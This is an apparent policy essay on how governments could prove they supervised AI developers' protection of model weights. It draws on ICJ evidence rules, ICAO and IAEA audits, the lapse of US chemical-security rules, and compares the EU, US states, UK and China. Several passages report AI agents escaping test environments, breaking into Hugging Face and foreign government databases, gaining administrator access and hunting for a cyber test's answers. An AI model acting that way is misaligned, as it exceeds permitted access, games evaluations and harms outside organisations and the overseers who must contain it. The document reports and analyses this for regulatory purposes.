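A state can pass a statute with heavy penalties and never enforce it. If a thief steals model weights and another country suffers the harm, the host state may have to show a court what its officials did in the months before the theft. Its best evidence would be records made at the time, such as inspection reports, correction orders and payrolls. Most of these would be secret, and the injured state would probably have seen none of them.

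### Who has to prove what

The injured state normally has to prove its case, as Argentina failed to do against Uruguay over the pulp mill. That is difficult when the complaint is that something did not happen. If nobody carried out an inspection, for example, the injured state has no inspection report to submit as evidence.

The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in its 2010 judgment on Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had arrested and expelled. Guinea complained that Congolese officials had denied him procedural protections. The Court held that it could not, as a general rule, require Guinea to prove this negative, because a public authority can usually produce documents to show that it followed a procedure. Congo asserted that its officials had told Diallo orally about his right to contact his consulate, but it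 offered no evidence, and the Court found a breach.

The Court added that missing documents prove less if the procedure would not normally produce any, or if many years have passed. Neither limit would help an AI regulator much, because an inspection normally ends in a written report. The rule exists because the authority holds the papers and the claimant does not. That reason applies just as well to inspections, even though a host state could object that the case concerned one person's procedural rights rather than the supervision of companies.

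Secrecy complicates proof. The Court can ask a state for documents and formally note a refusal, but it does not have to assume that the documents were damaging. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld some naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. In the Srebrenica case, the Court did not order Serbia to produce uncensored copies of its defence council's documents. It only noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions.

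A host state that keeps all its records secret may therefore avoid an adverse inference, but it also gives up its best defence. Suppose the injured state shows that the thief copied the weights from an unregistered server that had been online for a year. Judges may infer that nobody was inspecting the company, but under the Corfu Channel standard that inference must leave no room for reasonable doubt. An inspector might have visited and missed the server, and the host state could easily raise that doubt with a dated inspection report. Without one, it would have to rely on the judges to think of that possibility themselves.

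### What the records should contain

An authority's budget and staff list show whether its other claims are possible, since three inspectors cannot have carried out thirty thorough inspections in a year. The records should also compare planned and completed inspections, because a total of twelve is worrying if the authority had planned forty.

For each fault, the authority should record when inspectors found it, when the company had to fix it, when the company reported the repair, and when someone tested the repair. It should also record its reasons for imposing a sanction or deciding not to. Otherwise, a court cannot tell whether a warning was a considered decision or a sign of neglect.

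Averages can hide the worst cases. If a company fixes 18 faults in 10 days each and leaves two open for 300 days, the median repair time is 10 days. The authority should therefore also report the longest repair time and the number of overdue repairs.

The United States already publishes totals of this kind for a related task. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks how private contractors protect classified information. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), in the 2025 financial year the agency had more than 470 staff for this work, spent more than $160 million and completed more than 4,600 security reviews. It documented 815 violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities.

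Those totals make it credible that the state supervises, but they do not show how long the vulnerabilities had been open. GAO also held 12 focus groups with 80 of the agency's regional staff. In every group, participants complained that a centre meant to take work off the regional offices had too few people and did little to reduce risk. An outside auditor who interviews inspectors can find problems that annual totals do not show.

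### How aviation auditors score a state

Civil aviation has the best-developed system for checking how well governments supervise an industry. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, has run a safety audit programme since 1999. Its auditors examine the governments that license and inspect airlines, airports and pilots. They assess eight "critical elements". The table lists each element with its average score across 159 states, taken from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

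| Critical element | What the state must do | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | Pass an aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Adopt detailed rules that conform to international standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system | Set up an authority with defined functions, enough staff and enough money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
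| 4. Qualified staff | Set minimum qualifications and keep training people | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Give inspectors procedures, equipment and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing | Check that companies and people meet the requirements before they operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Plan and carry out continuing inspections of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
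| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Get faults corrected on time, with enforcement if necessary, and track progress | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The same eight elements would suit an authority that supervises AI developers. The first five prepare the state to supervise, and the last three cover the supervision itself. Element 7 also requires the state to watch anyone it appoints to inspect on its behalf, which would include private auditors.

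In its audits from 2022 to 2024, ICAO used a list of 790 questions, each tied to one element. An auditor marks each applicable question satisfactory or not satisfactory, and the score is the percentage of those questions marked satisfactory. A state with 730 applicable questions and 500 satisfactory answers scores 68.5%.

Every question counts equally, so an incomplete training file can lower a state's score as much as a failure to inspect an airline. ICAO partly corrects for this by calculating separate scores for elements 6 to 8 and for a set of priority questions that bear most directly on flight safety.

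The auditors also put the burden of proof on the state. If they cannot get enough evidence that it complies, they record a deficiency. They would therefore record one against a state that inspected diligently but kept no records, whereas that state might still win before the International Court of Justice if the claimant's evidence was weak. To close a finding, the state has to correct every deficiency in it, and ICAO has to verify the correction.

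From its headquarters in Montreal, ICAO can check mainly corrections to laws, regulations and written procedures. For most others, it has to send a team. In 2026 ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to assess how states oversee airlines' own safety management. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that the training covered how to tell whether people use a process or it exists only on paper.

### Better laws than inspections

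On average, states score about 15 percentage points higher on legislation than on surveillance. The gap was almost the same in 2014 and 2024, although both scores rose. The gap between legislation and the resolution of safety issues grew from about 19 points to 21. Over the decade, the five preparatory elements improved by an average of 9.6 points, while the last three improved by less than four points.

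Average scores were higher for legislation than for surveillance in all seven of ICAO's regions, in both years. In 2024 the gap ranged from about 7 points in Asia and the Pacific to 34 in Western and Central Africa. These regional averages don't show how many individual states follow the pattern, and some probably score lower on legislation than on surveillance. The surveillance questions may also be harder to satisfy, because a state can copy a model law but has to find and pay its own inspectors. That difficulty is a reason for a court assessing vigilance to look beyond the statute.

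The latest figures are similar. In July 2026 ICAO reported a worldwide average of 69% for 2025. The weakest areas were resolving safety issues, keeping enough qualified technical staff, and surveillance.

A good audit score may not last. Among states that ICAO had audited more than once in the previous decade, it counted 50 cases in which the score rose, by about 21 points on average, and 39 in which it fell, by about 15. An audit from several years ago is therefore poor evidence of supervision today. ICAO is considering time limits for old results but has not decided on any.

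A recent visit can also show that a state has corrected its faults. Nigeria's score rose from 70.23% to 91.45% after a validation mission in 2026, according to Omobola in the newspaper *Vanguard*. Validation missions check whether a state has fixed the faults that earlier auditors found, so the new score is based on more than the government's own claims.

ICAO's audit programme is producing findings faster than it closes them. In 2025 it carried out 20 activities, and seven others were postponed. Auditors recorded 2,862 findings and closed 985. Some of the closed findings may date from earlier audits, and states need time to make corrections, but at that rate the backlog grows by almost 1,900 a year. States can also delay scrutiny. From 2022 to 2024, ICAO carried out 97 activities and postponed ten at states' request. By the end of 2024, six member states had never been audited.

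It is also hard to show that the audits prevent crashes. Fatal accidents have fallen since the programme began, but ICAO credits better technology and other safety measures as well. A high audit score is good evidence that a government supervises, but weaker evidence that its supervision works.

Anyone can look up a state's scores by technical area in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, an online viewer that compares them with the global average. Publishing the scores gives governments a reason to improve and other states a reason to ask questions. Most of the information is harmless to publish because it concerns safety, but a published list of the ways into a data centre would help attackers.

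### Reviews that involve secrets

ICAO runs a separate programme for aviation security, which covers matters such as keeping bombs off aircraft. It does not publish detailed findings that could help an attacker, but a state can announce its own results. Oman's Civil Aviation Authority did so after an audit in February 2025 that covered all eight elements of its security system. Such announcements are generally weak evidence, because a state that did badly can choose not to announce its results.

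The International Atomic Energy Agency reviews how states protect nuclear material against theft and sabotage. Its International Physical Protection Advisory Service, which began in 1995, sends foreign experts to states that invite them. The experts compare the host's practice with international guidance and recommend improvements. The agency says the service had completed 100 missions in 60 states by 2023. The agency has also published 100 good practices from the missions, which spreads useful ideas without exposing any state's weaknesses.

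The host decides whether to publish the mission's report. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade posted the report of a 2017 follow-up mission after blacking out passages that could endanger security. Seven experts from five countries and the agency made four recommendations and 15 suggestions and identified five good practices. They also concluded that Australia had built on a 2013 mission to improve its system further.

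That report would help Australia in a dispute, because foreign experts saw the secret details and readers can see their overall judgement. It would help less if every mission ended in praise. A clean report is less convincing than a published recommendation that a later mission confirms the state has acted on.

The missions are voluntary, so a government with something to hide need not invite one. They also provide advice rather than a score, so outsiders cannot easily compare states. For AI developers, choosing the experts would also be a problem. The United States would be unlikely to let Chinese officials study the defences of its leading companies, and China might give little weight to a review by American allies. A mixed team that both governments trusted, perhaps with members from smaller neutral countries, would be more persuasive but harder to assemble.

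### When supervision stops

A state can build up years of good supervision records and then lose the power to add to them. From 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme to keep terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. By 2023 the department had identified about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. GAO's *Chemical Security* explains that each high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and that inspectors were to visit every two years. The government could order a company to correct its faults.

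The public could follow some of this work. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed 169 compliance inspections in June 2023 and 3,070 facilities with approved plans in its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics*. At that pace, inspectors would reach each of those facilities about every 18 months, which fits the agency's stated aim of every one to two years. One month may be unusual, but outsiders can use figures like these to test a claim about inspections without seeing any security plans.

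The programme depended on a law with an expiry date. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but a senator's objection kept the bill from coming up before the recess. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the Senate blocked the motion on 26 July. The programme's authority expired two days later.

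Compulsory supervision then stopped. Companies no longer had to report their dangerous chemicals, follow their security plans or admit inspectors. The government also stopped checking its terrorist watchlist for the names of about 500,000 people with access to the sites. Those checks cost about $500,000 a year and, according to the department, identified 13 people on the list. At their June 2023 pace, inspectors would have completed more than 6,000 further inspections by September 2026.

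At the end of September 2024, the agency still had 214 active employees in the two divisions that did most of its chemical security work. A year later, after cuts across the federal government, it had 52, and active staff filled a quarter of the authorised positions. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. They believed the officials who left had known individual sites well enough for companies to discuss weaknesses with them candidly.

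The lapse also damaged the evidence of earlier supervision. When GAO asked to examine the old inspection data, the agency no longer kept them in a readily accessible form, and GAO judged them too unreliable to use. As of June 2026 the agency had not assessed how ending the programme had affected security. If another country had asked the United States in 2026 to prove that it had been vigilant in 2022, officials might have struggled to do so.

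As of September 2026, no compulsory scheme had replaced the programme. Companies can still use ChemLock, a voluntary service, but the agency has cut most of its on-site assessments. GAO recommended a voluntary way to check workers against the watchlist. The department refused, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns, and asked GAO to treat the recommendation as settled.

The lapse alone does not show that the sites are unsafe, because companies may have kept their fences and guards. But vigilance requires the state's continuing attention, and part of that attention ended on a known date. The seabed judges required a sponsoring state's laws and measures to stay in force for as long as the company's contract lasted. By the same reasoning, the power to inspect AI developers should last for as long as they hold dangerous models. Legislators who want an expiry date to force a review could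 let the existing powers continue until they vote to change them.

### An evidence file for AI developers

An authority could keep the following file on the developers it supervises. Cleared reviewers, or judges in a closed hearing, could see the full records, and other states could see the summary.

| Record | Full version, kept secret | Summary for other states |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Conditions specific to each company | The law and the standard licence conditions |
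| Money and staff | Names, skills and clearances | Budget; posts authorised and filled |
| Coverage | Companies, sites and access lists | Number of licensed companies and the rule for selecting them |
| Inspections | Plans, reports and test results | Number planned and completed, by type, with reasons for any shortfall |
| Findings | Each fault and the evidence for it | Number opened and closed, by severity, after a delay |
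| Correction times | All dates for each fault | Median and longest times; number overdue, after a delay |
| Sanctions | Full decisions, including decisions not to punish | Orders and fines, without technical details |
| Foreign complaints | Intelligence and the full inquiry | Date, outcome and action taken, sent to the complaining state |
| Gaps | Effects on each site | Dates of any lapse in powers, money or staff |
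| Outside review | Complete report | Edited report and progress on its recommendations |

The delay matters because there are so few developers. A thief learns very little from a national total of 1,000 open faults at thousands of defence contractors. If a country has two licensed AI developers and reports one serious open fault, a thief has an even chance of guessing which company to attack. The authority could withhold figures on serious faults until the company fixes the faults, but it should set a deadline for disclosure, or a fault that nobody fixes would stay hidden for ever. If a fault is still open at the deadline, the summary could give its age but leave out the company and the type of weakness.

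Other governments may also suspect that officials wrote the file after a theft. To address this suspicion, the authority could calculate a digital fingerprint of the complete file every month and lodge it with a neutral body, such as the registry of an international court. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents. In a dispute, the judges could recalculate it from the file and check whether anyone had changed the records since that month.

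A fingerprint cannot show that the records were true when officials wrote them. To check that, outside reviewers would have to choose a few entries at random, interview the inspectors who made them, and repeat some of the tests. If a March report records that an alarm reached the guards within a minute, the reviewers can set off the alarm again and time how long it takes to reach them.

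## How do the United States, the European Union and others measure up?

Five questions give a rough measure of how well a government supervises the security of model weights. Does the law require developers to protect them? Is a public body responsible for enforcing that duty? Can that body inspect developers? Can it punish them? Has it done either? The last question is the hardest for outsiders to answer, because security agencies may help companies in private and publish nothing.

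How well a state supervises AI developers matters most in the countries where they work and store their models. The European Union mainly supervises companies whose engineers and servers are elsewhere. The United States hosts several of the leading developers, so a foreign government with a complaint would usually take it to the US government.

### The European Union's rules

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cyber security for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American export rule of January 2025.

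The Act doesn't define "adequate". Most of the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. A company that signs has to specify which attackers its defences should stop, including outside criminals and disloyal staff. For unreleased weights, the Code lists measures such as encryption, a register of every device that holds them, and alerts when someone copies them to an unapproved machine. A company may use other measures that achieve the same aims. It doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

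The Code also asks signatories to report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, to the Commission's AI Office within five days.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed any of it. Article 55 still binds Meta, which must show in some other way that its security is adequate. Christoph notes that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

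The Act is weaker on unreleased models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) traces the gap to three definitions. A "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, and "placing on the market" means making it available in the EU for the first time. If a developer used its strongest model only for its own research for a year, Article 55 might not cover that model, even though it is the one a thief would want most.

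The EU's AI Act clearly has some effect before a model is released, because a company has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model still in development will rank among the most advanced. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run, and the Code of Practice expressly protects unreleased weights. A company that has signed the Code and plans to sell its model in Europe is therefore probably covered during development. It is much less certain whether a company with no such plan is covered.

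### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can require documents, which could include a developer's security plan, its access lists and the results of its own simulated attacks. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. As Christoph explains, it may do this when the documents are insufficient or when the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, formally warns of a systemic risk. The evaluators can ask for the source code and for access to the model through its ordinary interface or by other technical means. Article 93 covers corrective measures.

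None of these articles gives officials a right to enter a building. Testing a model through its interface can show what it would help a criminal do, but not whether an old copy sits on an unguarded backup server. Elsewhere in EU law, the Digital Services Act lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms, and NIS 2, the general cyber security directive, lets national authorities inspect cloud and data centre companies. But NIS 2 concerns the company that runs the building, which may know little about who can read a customer's files.

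The Commission also couldn't send inspectors into an American data centre without American consent. For companies based outside the EU, its best means of pressure is access to the European market.

### What the AI Office has done

Before August, the Office relied on technical compliance dialogues with companies. The European Commission calls these "a first tool of choice" and said they would continue, and perhaps intensify, once its powers began.

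The AI Office used its new powers fairly soon. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring in the tips that a regulator without inspectors depends on.

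Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. She also mentioned the physical protection of infrastructure. Only some of the most advanced developers received the security questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. The Commission sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies.

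If a company ignores such a request, Euractiv explains, the Commission must first send a second one, and can then fine the company if it doesn't answer that either. This gives a careless company time to fix problems before it replies. It also gives the Commission a dated record of what it asked, which would help it show later that it had been vigilant.

In the autumn, the Office investigated OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the same argument would weaken the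 Office's authority over the weights of unreleased models.

The Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November. It had asked both companies about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the breaches affected the EU, and what security practices the companies had since changed (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). By early December it had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no order under Article 93 and no fine.

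This sequence of talks, voluntary documents and then formal requests is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. Four months is also too short to expect a fine. When the Digital Services Act began to apply to large platforms in 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. The more serious doubt is whether anyone will check the answers, because the Office has no inspector who could visit a developer to verify, for example, a claim that 40 people have access to its weights.

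The Office also has a small staff. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 people in six teams in July, including 34 in compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a policy group, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, counted only about 35 people working on enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

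That would be feasible for security. If a simulated attack takes six people 12 weeks, testing six developers once a year takes 432 person-weeks, or about ten full-time staff. The Office could find ten people for this if it had a legal right to run the tests and its safety team didn't also have to deal with biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. According to Christoph, the amendments to the AI Act would also make the Office responsible for many AI systems built on these models.

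Political pressure may matter as much as staffing. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. The AI Office will have that in mind if it considers its first fine against an American developer.

### The federal government of the United States

The American federal government has no binding rule on the security of model weights. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the government does not regulate the development of frontier models at all. The export rule of January 2025 came closest, but it was never enforced and was removed from the regulations in November 2026. The White House Accord is voluntary.

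The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these in August 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute. The agreements let government scientists examine a model both before and after release. The scientists look for dangerous abilities, for example in cyberattacks or biology, and for weaknesses in the model's safeguards.

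These reviews show the government which models would be most dangerous if stolen, which a licensing authority would need to know. But they do not examine the building where a model's weights are stored. A developer can also decline to take part, and a bad result gives the Center no power to order anything.

Some federal inspectors do enter AI companies. A developer that handles classified information for the armed forces must accept security reviews by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Those reviews concern the classified work, so a company could pass them all and still leave its commercial model badly protected on another network.

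The federal government has also actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears overregulation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. That could hurt the American position in a dispute. International law treats the United States as one state, so California's supervision counts in its favour. If the federal government blocked such supervision and put nothing in its place, it would make its own record worse.

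### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that addresses the unauthorised transfer or modification of unreleased weights by outsiders or staff. Unlike the European definitions, this wording clearly covers a model that a company keeps to itself. It should also cover a model that customers use over the internet, since the company has not released the weights.

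The law does not set a minimum for what a developer must promise in its framework. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the California State Assembly called the approach "light-touch" and noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general write rules on the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but under the final version the state's Department of Technology only sends recommendations to the legislature.

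Under California's SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public (Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*). The attorney general can sue for penalties. SB 53 gives neither body the right to enter a data centre, examine access logs or stage a test attack. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

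New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach but creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, where developers must file disclosure statements. This may be the law's most useful feature, because the department has enforced cyber security rules for banks and insurers since 2017 and already employs people who can judge a company's defences. The Act does not appear to give them the power to examine an AI developer on site as they would a bank.

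Illinois has gone furthest on checking developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires an annual third-party audit from 2028. Huxiu notes that the law expressly covers model development. If the audit compares a company's practice with its framework, it should include the protection of model weights. It would then be the first regular outside check of that protection under an American law.

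Requiring audits by law is clearly better than relying on developers' promises to arrange them, but if developers can choose their auditors, Illinois may repeat Gujarat's experience. The first audits are also more than a year away, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest enforcement action by an American state so far arose from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 4 August, several state attorneys general wrote to the company, complaining that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General 2026). The action did not involve a theft of weights, and California did not bring it under SB 53.

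OpenAI published its own account on 26 August. It acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised parts of its research infrastructure, as well as Hugging Face's systems. According to Xinhua, OpenAI was setting up more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. OpenAI maintained that the incident had not affected customer data or the functioning or availability of its products. Hugging Face found that the intruders had been looking for the answers to a cyber security test and had accessed five customer datasets.

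California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. The Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), added that the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

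California makes two legal claims. It alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control while ignoring signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges public nuisance, which means interference with rights shared by a whole community. A court can order a defendant to remove the danger behind a public nuisance. California is seeking penalties and restitution as well.

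The complaint covers much more than Hugging Face. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, about a third. The Attorney General also alleges that agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and that they gained administrator-level access in one attack on OpenAI's own systems.

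Both allegations bear on state supervision. If the one about foreign databases is true, another government has already suffered harm that began with a private AI company in California, and that government could ask what American officials did to prevent it. Administrator access would also be useful to someone trying to steal model weights. California does not claim the agents could have copied the weights, but a company that failed to stop its own software from taking over critical systems would have to explain why an outside attacker could not do the same.

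California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, asked OpenAI for comment on the lawsuit. The company's August report remains its fullest public account of the July attack. No court has yet ruled on any of California's claims.

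The case shows that an American state is willing to sue a leading developer. It did so four months after the attack, which is fast for a prosecutor. But enforcement began after the harm, and Hugging Face discovered the attack, not a public inspector. The state says its investigators then struggled to get a full list of incidents from the company, which had already admitted to several. An official who suspected that a developer guarded its weights poorly, but knew of no incident, would have even less to put in a subpoena.

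The nuisance claim might allow earlier action. American courts have long been willing to treat explosives stored dangerously close to homes as a nuisance before anything explodes. California could argue that badly guarded model weights are a similar hazard and ask a court to order better protection. It would first have to learn that the weights were badly guarded, and then persuade a judge that the comparison with explosives is sound.

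### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no statute that specifically requires developers to protect model weights. The government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles, under which developers should keep an inventory of their assets, control access to their models and test their security. The Code is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

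Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend the country's network security rules to large data centres. Regulators under those rules can inspect and fine. An inspector could therefore visit a data centre that stores a frontier model, but would examine the operator's service, not who at the developer can read the weights. The rules would not cover a British developer that keeps its models in a foreign data centre.

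The AI Security Institute is probably the strongest public body of its kind. In December it found that OpenAI's latest models could take over a hardened network. It has the skills that the AI Office needs and regularly tests models for developers that give it access. But it is part of a government department and has no statutory basis, so a company can refuse it entry and it cannot order anyone to fix a server. If it learned of an exposed model during a voluntary test, it could warn the company and tell ministers, who would have few specific powers to use.

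The institute's work shows foreign governments that Britain understands the danger. Without powers to act, this understanding could hurt the British case as much as help it, because ministers could not plead ignorance.

### China

China has a general rule that probably covers model weights. Its Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to protect the electronic data on them from leaks and theft, and weights are electronic data. Companies must grade their systems by importance and protect them accordingly. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised the maximum fines and added an article on AI that calls for stronger risk monitoring and security supervision.

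A second set of rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023 and applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, the provider must complete a security assessment and register the algorithm. The Measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, and the European definitions may do the same. The Cybersecurity Law contains no such exemption.

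The Cyberspace Administration of China leads enforcement of these rules for AI services, and the police are responsible for much of network security. A 2018 regulation lets police enter a company's offices and server rooms, question managers, copy records and check whether protective measures work. They can also search its systems remotely for weaknesses, after telling the company the time and scope of the search. On paper, these inspection powers are stronger than any in Europe or the United States. Authorities can also order corrections, impose fines, suspend a business and revoke its licence.

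Outsiders cannot see whether anyone uses these powers to protect weights. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of registered AI services, and police publicise some penalties for lax network security. Neither source shows how many frontier developers the authorities inspected, what faults they found or how long companies took to fix them. Much official attention to AI also goes to the content models produce, which has little to do with theft.

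Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the state has less to guard, but this does not excuse a failure to protect the models they keep private. A foreign government may also suspect that Chinese officials inspect a company's weights to obtain the model as well as to protect it. Due diligence does not forbid mixed motives, but if an inspection left a copy in a government laboratory, the state would have one more copy to protect.

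### The answers side by side

| Government | Binding rule on weights? | Competent authority? | Power to inspect? | Power to punish? | Record of using its powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, but doubtful for some unreleased models | AI Office | Documents and models, but not developers' premises | Yes, fines and orders | Formal requests since August 2026, some on theft; no fine or order announced |
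| US federal government | No | None for weights | Only for classified work | No specific power | Voluntary tests of models |
| California | Yes, to follow a framework the company writes | Attorney general, with the Office of Emergency Services | No, only subpoenas | Yes, through a court | One suit, under older laws and after harm |
| New York | Similar, from January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Filings, with no apparent right of entry | Yes | None yet |
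| Illinois | Similar, with an annual audit from 2028 | Attorney general | Through a private auditor | Yes | None yet |
| United Kingdom | No specific rule | None; AI Security Institute tests models | Only if the company agrees | No specific power | Frequent tests of models, none published on how companies store weights |
| China | Yes, as part of a general duty | Cyberspace Administration, police and others | Yes, on site and remotely | Yes | No published record on weights |

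No government in the table has published a record of inspecting how a frontier developer guards its weights. The European Union comes closest to meeting the courts' standard because it has a binding rule, an authority and the start of a record, though it cannot enter a developer's building. China might do better if it opened its records to outside review. The United States, whose duty is probably the heaviest, relies on promises and a few state laws.

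Europe looks better in the table than it might in a dispute over a particular theft. The EU's supervision would not be at issue if someone stole weights from a developer in California, but it would be if the victim were a European developer such as Mistral in France. The French government might answer that it had handed supervision to the Commission, but the fisheries opinion does not settle who is liable in such a case. France therefore has a reason to check that the AI Office actually supervises developers.

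### Are light rules a reasonable first step?

Supporters of the American state laws would reject a comparison that starts from inspections and penalties. They argue that governments do not yet know enough to write good rules. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, call this an evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may lock in policies that do not work, but one that waits leaves the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies, which have most of the expertise, disclose how they manage risks. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can write better laws later.

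The report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and expects California to do more, including strengthening independent assessment and ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute, in a report published three weeks earlier, argues that mandatory transparency also holds developers to their safety commitments, so a company can no longer quietly drop one.

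This argument has much merit. The RAND experts who disagreed about how many people can safely have access to model weights would have struggled to write a statute in 2024. A detailed European or American rule from that year might have required defences against human hackers but overlooked automated ones. New York and Illinois adopted the main features of California's law within a year, and Illinois added an audit. International law also gives a state some time to build its capacity and largely lets it choose its methods.

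The argument works less well for theft than for other risks. Officials can learn from a company's framework how it tests for dangerous abilities, and they can compare published test results. But the company has to leave the useful details of its weight security out of the public version. SB 53 also does not require a developer to report a theft that has injured nobody. Ten companies could therefore have their weights stolen without the state receiving a report, and legislators later reviewing that record would conclude that theft was rare.

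The two sides also disagree about whether public bodies can verify what companies claim. Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach that empowers them to do so, while ARI finds no systematic way of doing it in the law. ARI has the better case on the security of weights, since no official can test a developer's defences under SB 53. California could answer that its attorney general has issued subpoenas and has now filed a lawsuit, but he did so after an attack that the whole industry already knew about.

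Whether a first step is still reasonable depends on what has happened since. When California passed SB 53 in September 2025, its legislators could fairly say that much of the danger was hypothetical. Ziosi and colleagues write that such risks have since become documented concerns, with models finding unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. A government that learns this and strengthens its law in the next session is still acting diligently, but if it kept the same law for five years, it could no longer argue that the danger was hypothetical.
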